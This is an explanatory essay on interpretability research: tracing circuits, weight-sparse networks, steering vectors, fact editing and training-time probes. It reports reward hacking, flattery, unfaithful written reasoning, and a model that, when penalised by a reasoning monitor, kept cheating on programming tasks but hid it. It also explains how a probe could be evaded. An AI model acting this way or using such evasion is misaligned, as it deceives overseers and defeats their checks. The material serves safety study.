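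Models prepare some of their output in advance, so researchers can study more than the choice of a single token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green", which changed the likely last word of the line, but only when they did so at the line break. This is good evidence of a plan covering a line of verse, but the researchers knew where the line would end and what it had to rhyme with. They would have no such fixed point at which to look for a plan for a program or a negotiation.

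They came closest to explaining behaviour in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to please a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The reward model supposedly had biases, such as liking poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. One feature represented these biases and was active in all 100 short dialogues the team tried, but in only one of the same 100 questions without the dialogue format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. After answering a question about law schools, the model went on to recommend calling the emergency number in 42 per cent of answers and to encourage voting in 56 per cent. Suppressing the same features reduced these rates to 6 and 0 per cent.

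Here one set of features helped to cause several different behaviours, so it explains more than the choice of a single token, though it does not explain every behaviour equally well. The model had also learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, and most of the push towards "chocolate" came from cooking features unrelated to the biases. The team knew what the model had been trained to do, which made the right features much easier to recognise. An investigator who began with only a few hours of an agent's odd behaviour would first have to guess at possible causes.

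Researchers can also study the causes of long behaviour without examining the network's internals, by treating each sentence the model writes as a unit. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues had models that reason in writing produce many continuations from the same point, some after a given sentence and some after a replacement with a different meaning. They measured how much the sentence mattered by how much the replacement changed the final answers. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter most. This method identifies the few places in a long text where a graph would be worth making.

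Studying the written reasoning sentence by sentence works less well when that reasoning did not produce the answer, as with the cosine that Claude claimed to calculate. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer the user suggested, the written working changed to fit. Studying the working alone would have treated the false calculation as a real step. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what researchers know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow and reason in ways that nobody can yet trace.

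## Training a network so that it can be traced

Researchers have mostly tried to explain networks that were trained only to give good answers. A developer can instead change the training so that it produces a network people can follow. Some researchers have attempted this deliberately, and Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer became readable after ordinary architectural changes, suggests that it can also happen by accident.

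### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and banks should use models that people can understand directly instead of black boxes with explanations attached.

One of Rudin's arguments is that any explanation of a black box is wrong somewhere. By an explanation she means a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. If it agrees in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the original in the other 10 per cent. Even a close match can mislead, because the two models may reach the same answers from different information. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the reoffending scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program used by courts. That model used race, so ProPublica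 concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model could imitate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS does not.

This premise is a strong objection to explanations that only imitate a network's outputs. It is a weaker objection to explanations that researchers test by intervening inside the network, since an intervention can show which information the network uses. But these explanations are also incomplete, as the error nodes in attribution graphs show. When an explanation is nearly complete, as it is for networks trained on modular addition, Rudin's conclusion tends to follow, because people can use the explanation instead of the network.

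Her other premise is that simple models often perform as well as complex ones. She reports that a model with three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. The team gained more from being able to read the models, which helped them find and correct faults in the data.

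Rudin limits this premise mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something, such as age or income. It often holds there. A language model receives only a string of tokens and has to learn what matters in them. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that linear models and similarly transparent ones were insufficient for complex language tasks. For example, a table of which word tends to follow which is easy to read, but it cannot be used to close a quotation that began twenty words earlier. For language, then, the practical alternative to an opaque network is a network that is easier to trace.

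### Forcing most weights to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to be zero. A zero weight has no effect, so a researcher tracing the network can ignore it.

After each training step, the software keeps only the weights furthest from zero in each table and sets the others to zero. If a neuron's weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −1.2 and the limit is two, 0.9 and −1.2 remain. A weight set to zero can return if a later training step makes it large enough. Training begins with all the weights in use, and the limit tightens gradually until about one weight in a thousand is left in the sparsest networks. A neuron with only a few inputs has less capacity to combine unrelated information, and the limit also discourages the spreading of one concept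 over many neurons.

The team then looked for circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each requiring the network to choose between two ways of continuing some code. A node in these circuits is a neuron, an attention channel (one number in a head's internal vectors) or a point where a component reads or writes one number of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit by pruning, they gave every node an on-off switch and fixed the nodes that were off at their average activation. An optimiser then searched for the fewest nodes that would keep the loss on the task down to 0.15, at which the network typically gives the right answer a probability of 86 per cent.

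### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it in four steps:

1. One number in the residual stream records a single quotation mark, and another records a double one.
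2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
4. A positive copy raises the score of the double mark, and a negative copy raises that of the single mark.

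Invented numbers show how the third step works. Suppose the string opens with a double mark, ten other tokens are in view, and the head gives the mark a score of 6 and each of the others a score of 0. Attention converts scores to proportions by raising *e* to each score, so the mark receives

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 10 × e⁰) = 403 / 413 = 98%

of the attention. If the type neuron is at +1 on the mark and 0 elsewhere, the head copies 0.98 to the end of the string, and the network closes it with a double mark. With a single mark the copy is −0.98.

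The network could still do the task after Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, but it did much worse when they ablated only the circuit. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team therefore thinks someone could have found this mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

Gao and colleagues used a second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, to predict a mistake. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a list inside a list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, so the network correctly closes both. Among 40 tokens they average 0.05, so it should wrongly close only one. They found that the whole network,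 not just the pruned circuit, fails this way on long lists. Ordinary networks of similar ability also failed. Correctly predicting an unexpected mistake is a harder test of an explanation than reproducing answers the researchers already knew.

The other circuits were less tidy. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team left 59 further components out of its simplified account. The team could only partly explain a third task, which tracks whether a variable is a string or a set. They chose all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

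### What sparsity costs, and how size changes the trade

Gao and colleagues compared two networks with about the same loss on Python code, a sparse one and a dense one, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero. The circuits in the sparse network were roughly 16 times smaller on average. In a network of fixed size, though, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. So there is a trade-off here between interpretability and accuracy, which Rudin calls a myth for tabular data.

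Widening a network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives each neuron fewer inputs. If a layer has 20,000 nonzero weights leading into it, doubling its neurons from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces the average from 20 inputs per neuron to 10. Gao and colleagues found that this eased the trade-off, improving the network's predictions and making its circuits smaller. This fits ARC's experience with networks for finding the second-largest number, where the version people could follow needed more neurons than the one training produced. More training data also improved predictions but generally enlarged the circuits.

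The improvement has not carried over to large networks. Gao and colleagues could not scale their networks beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones of comparable ability. Better software could reduce the gap, but part of it comes from the hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply whole blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units designed for blocks, and about 60 trillion in its other units. Gao and colleagues conclude that such networks are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

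### Outside tests of the sparse networks

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the work on networks trained on simple stories. Sparse networks usually had smaller circuits, as OpenAI had reported, although the difference was small on one of three tasks. But the pruning could also find circuits for things the network does not do. After "when", a man's name and an action, the network should predict "he". Drori instead asked for a circuit that predicted "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced one with about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task.

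Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her", to match the first name. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could get them right by picking the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many of Drori's circuits seem to have done this, because they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The whole network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent on those sentences, so it must have used a different method.

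Drori set ablated nodes to zero instead of to their average values, as OpenAI did. This produced smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't settle whether sparse training makes networks easier to understand. They weaken the 16-fold comparison, because a pruned circuit's size may reflect how few nodes can be made to do a task rather than how many the network uses. The bracket experiment is more reliable evidence because its prediction held in the unpruned network.

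Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights without pruning. They ablated a weight, recorded where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as when the current word is "import" or "from". They then tested the rule by keeping the weight only where the rule applied, which should restore at least 75 per cent of the performance lost by ablating it. Keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply should restore at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to work on new text.

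| Network | Kind | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, trained on Python | sparse | 15% |
| Drori's, trained on simple stories | sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's, trained on the same stories | dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, trained on varied text | dense | 0.4% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because those networks share a design and training data. They support the claim that sparsity helps. But at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse networks have no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a role that the rules could not express, since the rules were based only on a few nearby tokens. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

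### Linking a sparse network to a dense one

In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a new model a downside of the method. The team accepted this because the method makes the circuits so clean. A sparse network that explains a dense one already in use would be more useful.

Gao and colleagues tried this with small four-layer networks. They trained a sparse network alongside an existing trained dense one, with "bridges" between them before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense network's activations into the sparse network's and back. Training penalized inaccurate translations and any difference between the dense network's predictions and those of mixed runs, in which one network computes the first layers and the other computes the rest.

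To test the link, the team gave the networks a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse network, one number records the type of mark. They changed it to the value it would have for a single mark and translated this change into the dense network. The dense network's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a number that records whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the probability of a colon rose, but less.

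This shows that a readable quantity in one network can correspond to a usable direction in another. It doesn't show that the dense network follows the same steps, and two hand-picked numbers are a small sample. The bridges could also create part of the correspondence, as the flexible maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments did, but this is less likely because the bridges are much simpler.

### Other networks built to be read

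Another option is to limit how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer network on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and let only the 8 strongest act on each token. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons, then used them to predict which new passages would activate each neuron. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in a dense network with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing.

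The network's circuits are also small. It completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", and 11 neurons are enough to preserve 95 per cent of the probability it gives that word. Ablating those 11 neurons reduces the probability to a fifth of its original value. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to meet the same standard.

The sparse network needed wider layers than the dense network with the same loss, which had only 1,024 neurons per layer. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. That is a modest increase if it holds for larger networks, but they tested it only on this one small design. The stories also require little abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

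The largest attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the start-up Guide Labs released in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. The company first labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to matters of style. It then placed a layer of concepts between the transformer and the output, so that the score of each possible token is a plain sum:

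score = contributions of the concepts + a remainder

Suppose the score for "goal" is 3.0, made up of 2.1 from the concept "football", 0.6 from "sports news" and a remainder of 0.3. Deleting "football" then lowers the score by exactly 2.1. Rudin's first premise does not apply to this sum, because the explanation is part of the model's own calculation. A concept's label can still be wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The label would then be an incomplete description of the concept, even though the arithmetic was right.

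Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models, trained across a thousandfold range of computation, the concept layer reduced efficiency slightly, and the loss did not grow with size. These results are encouraging, but they are the developer's own measurements, and the model is transparent only at its last step. The sum shows that "football" raised the score of "goal", but the transformer that computes whether "football" applies is as hard to trace as any other. They say they do not claim that the entire model is understandable.

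### The missing demonstration at the frontier

The method that needs little extra compute therefore explains only the last step, and the method that exposes the steps in between needs too much compute for large models. Nobody has shown that a model near the frontier can be trained to be traceable throughout with a practical amount of compute. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, whose training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At the current efficiency of their method, a sparse equivalent would need 100 to 1,000 times as many, or between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶. Even the lower figure is above Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵, and the resulting model would only match one several generations old.

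More efficient training might not be enough to make complex behaviour traceable. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for such behaviour would be extremely large even in the best case, and they accept that some behaviour may have no simple description. They suggest explaining less, for instance by linking a sparse network to a frontier model only for a narrow set of tasks that involve deception or refusing requests. This would leave most of the model unexplained but could help developers argue that it is safe in those respects.

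## Steering and editing a network without a full explanation

Developers often change the behaviour of large language models without tracing how those models work. They rewrite the instructions, train on more examples, or alter some activations, then check the effect. How much they need to know about the model depends on what they want to control.

### Five kinds of control

| Kind of control | Least knowledge it needs | Example |
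|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | a regularity that holds in the relevant conditions | a model makes more mistakes as sums get longer |
| Detecting a state | a reliable sign of that state | an activation pattern that accompanies made-up names |
| Pushing behaviour | a causal lever | a direction that makes answers more polite |
| Repairing a mechanism | its location, and what else depends on it | changing one outdated fact and nothing else |
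| Guaranteeing an absence | an account that covers every case | showing that no prompt makes a model reveal a password |

Steering a network's behaviour requires a cause in Woodward's sense, meaning a variable that changes the behaviour when someone intervenes on it. A correlation is enough for prediction, as when a barometer reading predicts a storm, but not for steering. The person intervening doesn't have to know why the intervention works.

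Repairing one behavior is harder than steering a model because the repair has to leave the model's other behavior unchanged. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users to an extreme degree. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* recounts that the problem became apparent only from user reports after release. OpenAI withdrew the update, which removed the flattery along with whatever else the update had changed. To fix only the flattery, the company would have needed to know which part of the model or its training to change, and what else that change would affect.

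A guarantee has to cover every case, but it doesn't have to check each one separately, as the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues show. A thousand failed attempts to extract a password are only weak evidence that an untried prompt would also fail.

### Whether a controller needs a model

A result in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, seems to rule out good control without understanding. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) stated it in the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

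In their set-up, a system is in one of several states, a regulator responds with an action, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if the outcome varies as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure the variation by entropy, where p(z) is the probability of outcome z:

H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Suppose that cold and mild days are equally common, and that a regulator switches the heating in a house on or off:

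| | Heating on | Heating off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | comfortable | chilly |
| Mild day | stuffy | comfortable |

A regulator that heats a house or not according to a coin toss leaves it comfortable half the time, chilly a quarter of the time and stuffy a quarter of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 1.5 bits. A regulator that heats only on cold days always leaves the house comfortable, which reduces the entropy to 0.

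Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state with the same action. If a regulator sometimes used two actions in one state, and they led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always using the action with the more common outcome. So in a best regulator, all the actions used in one state must lead to the same outcome, and dropping all but one of them doesn't change the outcome. The action is then a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system.

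This is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose the house also has a valve that floods it. A regulator that opens the valve every day produces the same outcome every day, so the outcome's entropy is 0 and the regulator counts as optimal. Its action is a constant function of the weather, so it also counts as a model of the weather, even though it contains no information about it. The theorem also assumes that the regulator's action can depend on the exact state of the system, which is often the hard part.

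John Wentworth raised objections of this sort in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proved a stronger version. In his version, the regulator receives data about the system, has to compress them into a memory, and only later receives its goal. If the possible goals are varied enough, the memory must keep all the information in the data about the system's state. Such a memory is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. But the theorem only concerns what the regulator contains, so an engineer could train one that meets Wentworth's condition without understanding either the regulator or the system.

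A thermostat can keep a house at one set temperature with almost no information about the house. If the house loses 100 watts for each degree of difference between inside and outside, keeping it at 20 degrees when it is 5 degrees outside takes 1,500 watts, so a 2,000-watt heater has to run 75 per cent of the time. If someone opens a window and the loss rises to 120 watts per degree, the heater has to run 90 per cent of the time. The thermostat produces both results by switching the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, without any information about the heat loss or the window.

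A thermostat works because its thermometer measures the quantity the owner cares about and because heating reliably warms the room. If an electrician mistakenly connected it to an air conditioner, the same rule would make a cold room colder. Feedback also acts only after something has gone wrong, so a regulator driven by errors cannot be perfect, as Ashby noted in his 1956 textbook. A half-degree drift in a room does no harm, but some of a language model's most important failures may be rare or impossible to undo. Its developer also has no instrument that measures honesty as a thermometer measures temperature.

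The newsletter Hyperdimensional compares language models to steam engines, which people knew worked long before they understood the underlying mechanics. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and engineers spent over a century improving the design before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824. They knew how an engine responded to more fuel or a wider valve, and that was enough to run mines and mills. But some of the boilers they built exploded, and one explosion, on the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than a thousand people.

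Theory added a limit that tinkering could not have established. The share of heat that any engine can turn into work is at most

1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 150 degrees Celsius and a condenser at 40, the limit is 1 − 313/423, or 26 per cent. No number of disappointing engines could have shown that a cleverer one would not exceed it. This is a guarantee of an absence, and it needed no description of any particular engine's parts. Nobody has a comparable law for the behaviour of language models, but the example shows that a guarantee can come from a short general theory as well as from a complete inventory.

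### How a steering vector works

The simplest causal lever inside a language model is a steering vector, a direction that someone adds to the activations to push behaviour one way. To make one, a researcher collects texts that have some property and similar texts that lack it, runs the model on both sets, and records the residual stream at one layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

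v = average of h with the property − average of h without it

During later runs, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer:

h ← h + αv

Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in *Activation Addition* (2023) that a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", can be enough to steer a model. Nina Rimsky and colleagues averaged the differences in activations over many pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which reduces the influence of accidental differences between two texts.

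Suppose activations have only two dimensions. Two polite answers have the activations (3, 2) and (5, 2), which average (4, 2), and two rude ones have (1, 1) and (3, 1), which average (2, 1). Subtracting the rude average from the polite average gives the steering vector, (2, 1). If a new prompt gives (1, 1), adding the vector once moves it to (3, 2), the activation of the first polite answer.

Building the vector didn't require knowing what the two numbers stand for. But if the first tracks politeness and the second tracks length, because the polite examples happened to be longer, the vector also lengthens the answers, and the person using it may not notice. Strong steering also moves the activations far from anything in the examples, to (11, 6) when α = 5. Later layers may never have processed such values in training, and strongly steered models often start repeating themselves or writing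 nonsense.

In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet for a day in May 2024. The steering used a feature from the company's sparse autoencoder that was active for mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. In the research behind the demonstration, Anthropic held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, and the model described itself as the bridge. When someone asked the public version how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The feature clearly had a causal effect on what the model wrote, but steering with it was imprecise because it brought the bridge into an answer to an unrelated question.

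Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues applied steering to character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their software takes a description of a trait, writes instructions that encourage or discourage it, and computes a vector from the model's answers. They mainly studied malice, flattery and making things up, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a vector strengthened the trait. Subtracting it reduced a trait that further training had made worse, but also tended to lower the model's score on a general knowledge test.

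Adding the unwanted vector *during* training worked better. The vector already shifts the model toward the behavior in the training examples, so training changes the weights less in that direction. When the researchers then remove the vector, the model behaves more as it did before training. This limited the change in character while reducing the model's general ability less. Researchers can therefore limit a change without knowing which circuits would have carried it out, as long as they have a direction that corresponds to it.

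### Steering compared with simply asking

A developer who wants politer answers can also write "be polite" in the prompt. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford compared the two approaches in *AxBench* (2025), using versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to get the model to include a given concept in its answers to ordinary requests. A language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the request and fluency.

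The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one of them lowers it sharply. An answer with 2, 1 and 1 points scores 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, while one with 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing the concept in so strongly that the text becomes incoherent.

Prompting steered the model best, followed by methods that retrain some of the weights. Steering with an average difference, as in the two-dimensional example, did much worse, and steering with sparse autoencoder features did worse still. The average difference did do well at detecting whether a concept was present in a text, so a direction can be useful for detecting a concept even if it works poorly for steering.

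Later work in 2025 narrowed the gap. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, the Stanford group trained steering vectors on pairs of better and worse answers and came considerably closer to the performance of prompting. Their vectors also kept suppressing a concept under attacks that overrode a written instruction. *HyperSteer*, which trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a written request, reported results similar to those of prompting. Another group found that autoencoder features steer far better when researchers choose them by their effect on the output rather than by the texts that activate them.

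The survey by Barez and colleagues from November 2026 lists steering among the ways to control a model, but says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. On this evidence, a developer who can put the desired behaviour into words has little reason to start with a steering vector. Vectors are more useful when users might argue the model out of its instructions, or when the developer wants to vary the strength of an effect smoothly. *AxBench* tested neither case. Its result is consistent with the idea that developers can change a network's behaviour without being able to explain it, since prompting requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

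### Editing a fact

Steering acts while the model is running, whereas editing permanently changes its weights, usually to replace one fact with another. Researchers at first hoped to edit a fact by finding where the model stores it.

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues developed a method for this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their search method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. They then restored one activation at a time to its value from the run without noise and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Over many facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer,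 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. Further tests suggested that the model retrieves the fact in the MLP layers there.

Their editing method treats one table of weights in such an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key, which represents the subject, into a value. A simplified version changes the output for one key k to a chosen target:

new w = w + (target − w·k) × k / (k·k)

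Suppose w is (2, 1), and that a positive output means Paris and a negative one means Rome. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0), which gives an output of 2, meaning Paris. To change the answer to Rome, the researcher sets the target to −2, and the weights become (−2, 1). But if the key for the Louvre is (0.8, 0.6), its output falls from 2.2 to −1, so its answer also changes to Rome because the two keys overlap. The full method uses statistics about other keys to choose a change that disturbs them less, though it cannot avoid every overlap.

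The method worked well on the facts that Meng and colleagues tested, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored them. Peter Hase and colleagues checked this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they found almost no relation between the tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits there. Edits often succeeded in layers other than those identified by tracing. The researchers also tried variants of the editing task that resembled causal tracing more closely. In one variant, tracing helped predict whether an edit would succeed, but the edited layer alone was a far better predictor.

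This can happen because tracing and editing involve different changes. Tracing identifies activations that, when restored, are enough to bring back the old answer. An edit only has to produce a new answer, and it can do that at any point in the computation. Suppose a middle layer adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". An edit that makes a later layer subtract 5 from "Seattle" and add 5 to "Portland" can change the answer even though the middle layer still adds 3.

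So a successful edit is weak evidence about how the model worked before the edit. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch made the same point in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They searched for the best possible edit at each of several randomly chosen places in a model, and found that such edits could work as well as retraining the whole model. A correct explanation can also be a poor guide to the easiest place to intervene.

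These results concern whether an edit changes the answer. An edit also has to update the facts that depend on the changed one and leave unrelated facts alone. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model's answers should also place it in Italy and send a visitor from Berlin south. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 edits for such effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Methods that edit the weights often failed to update these related facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Akshat Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that as edits accumulate, a model gradually loses earlier edits and other abilities, then deteriorates abruptly.

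Knowing the mechanism seems to help more with repairs of this kind. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues distinguished components that matter to the output from those that look up the fact. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the researchers rephrased the question, had fewer side effects, and were harder to undo by retraining. This limits what we can conclude from Hase's result. Researchers can change an answer by editing many different parts of a model, but if the old fact is still in the model, another question may bring it out.

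### Steering the training itself

Goodfire proposes using such knowledge earlier, while the weights are still changing. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, compares ordinary training, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the set-up and start again, to a machine without feedback. Intentional design would add feedback by inspecting what each training example is about to teach the model and letting the developer accept only part of it.

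The essay's illustration is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the arithmetic and also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two, Goodfire takes the gradient g, which determines how training would change the residual stream, and compares it with the direction d of each sparse autoencoder feature:

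contribution of a feature = average over tokens of (activation × d·g)

If g is (2, 1) at some token, a pirate feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 3 contributes 6, and an arithmetic feature with direction (0, 1) and activation 2 contributes 2. The developer can read the feature labels to see what the example would teach. In Goodfire's real case, the list also included encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So", which nobody had meant to teach.

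Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the examples still reward pirate speech, so the model learns to produce it in another way that the deleted direction does not cover. Goodfire's principle is therefore to avoid working against the training process. *Persona Vectors*, one of the inspirations for this principle, supplies the unwanted push during training so that the model does not have to learn it. Goodfire concedes that a developer could solve the pirate problem by other means, such as rewriting the examples. It also says that its current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviour, and that broad traits such as caution or wordiness are among the easier targets. It argues that shaping such behaviour does not require a complete explanation of the model.

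The main evidence comes from an attempt to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader. Because Gemini is slow and expensive to run, the paper trains cheaper probes on the model's activations to imitate its judgements. One probe estimates whether the model has made up a particular detail. Others grade the model's retraction or correction of the claim. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to get higher grades.

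Critics object that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. OpenAI documented a case of this in 2025. A monitor checked a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks, and when OpenAI penalised those signs, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A probe could fail in the same way. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two activations, which are (0.9, 0.4) when the model writes a false claim. Training could shift them to (0.1, 0.9) without changing the text, and the probe would no longer detect the false claim.

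Goodfire addresses this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model from before the training. The copy processes the text that the new model writes. Because the copy's weights never change, the new model can affect its grade only by writing different text, not by moving information around internally. Goodfire says that this kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning and that, unexpectedly, the probe could still detect hallucinations when applied to the trained model.

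The frozen copy blocks one way to evade the probe, but a model could still learn phrasings that the frozen copy's probe misjudges, such as claims too vague to register as made up. With hallucinations, researchers can check for this by comparing the claims with the facts. They have no comparable way to check for hidden intentions, so success with hallucinations does not show that the method would work on deception. Goodfire's founders partly accept this objection in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where they agree that the techniques are immature and probably should not be used on frontier models yet.

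Even if the method works, it has a further drawback. Many researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent test of a finished model, and a tool used in training can no longer provide one. Goodfire suggests using tools that take little compute in training and different, more thorough ones for the final test. It admits that this is hypothetical, and that most current tools share assumptions about how networks represent things. A model that learned to evade one tool might therefore evade several.

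Developers can also use such measurements to change the training data, without training against a probe directly. In September 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models and their training data, described work of this kind by Goodfire. Before a full training run, Goodfire predicted how the model's behaviour would change, traced a decline in safety to individual examples in the data, and tested targeted changes to reduce it. This is closer to repair than steering is, because the developer learns which examples to change. However, it requires access to the training data, which most companies keep secret.

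### Goodfire inside OpenAI

OpenAI has since named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which quotes OpenAI's statement. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

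Goodfire's announcement matches this account. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes the announcement as promising "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems" to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. The magazine calls these details the vaguest of the four agreements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

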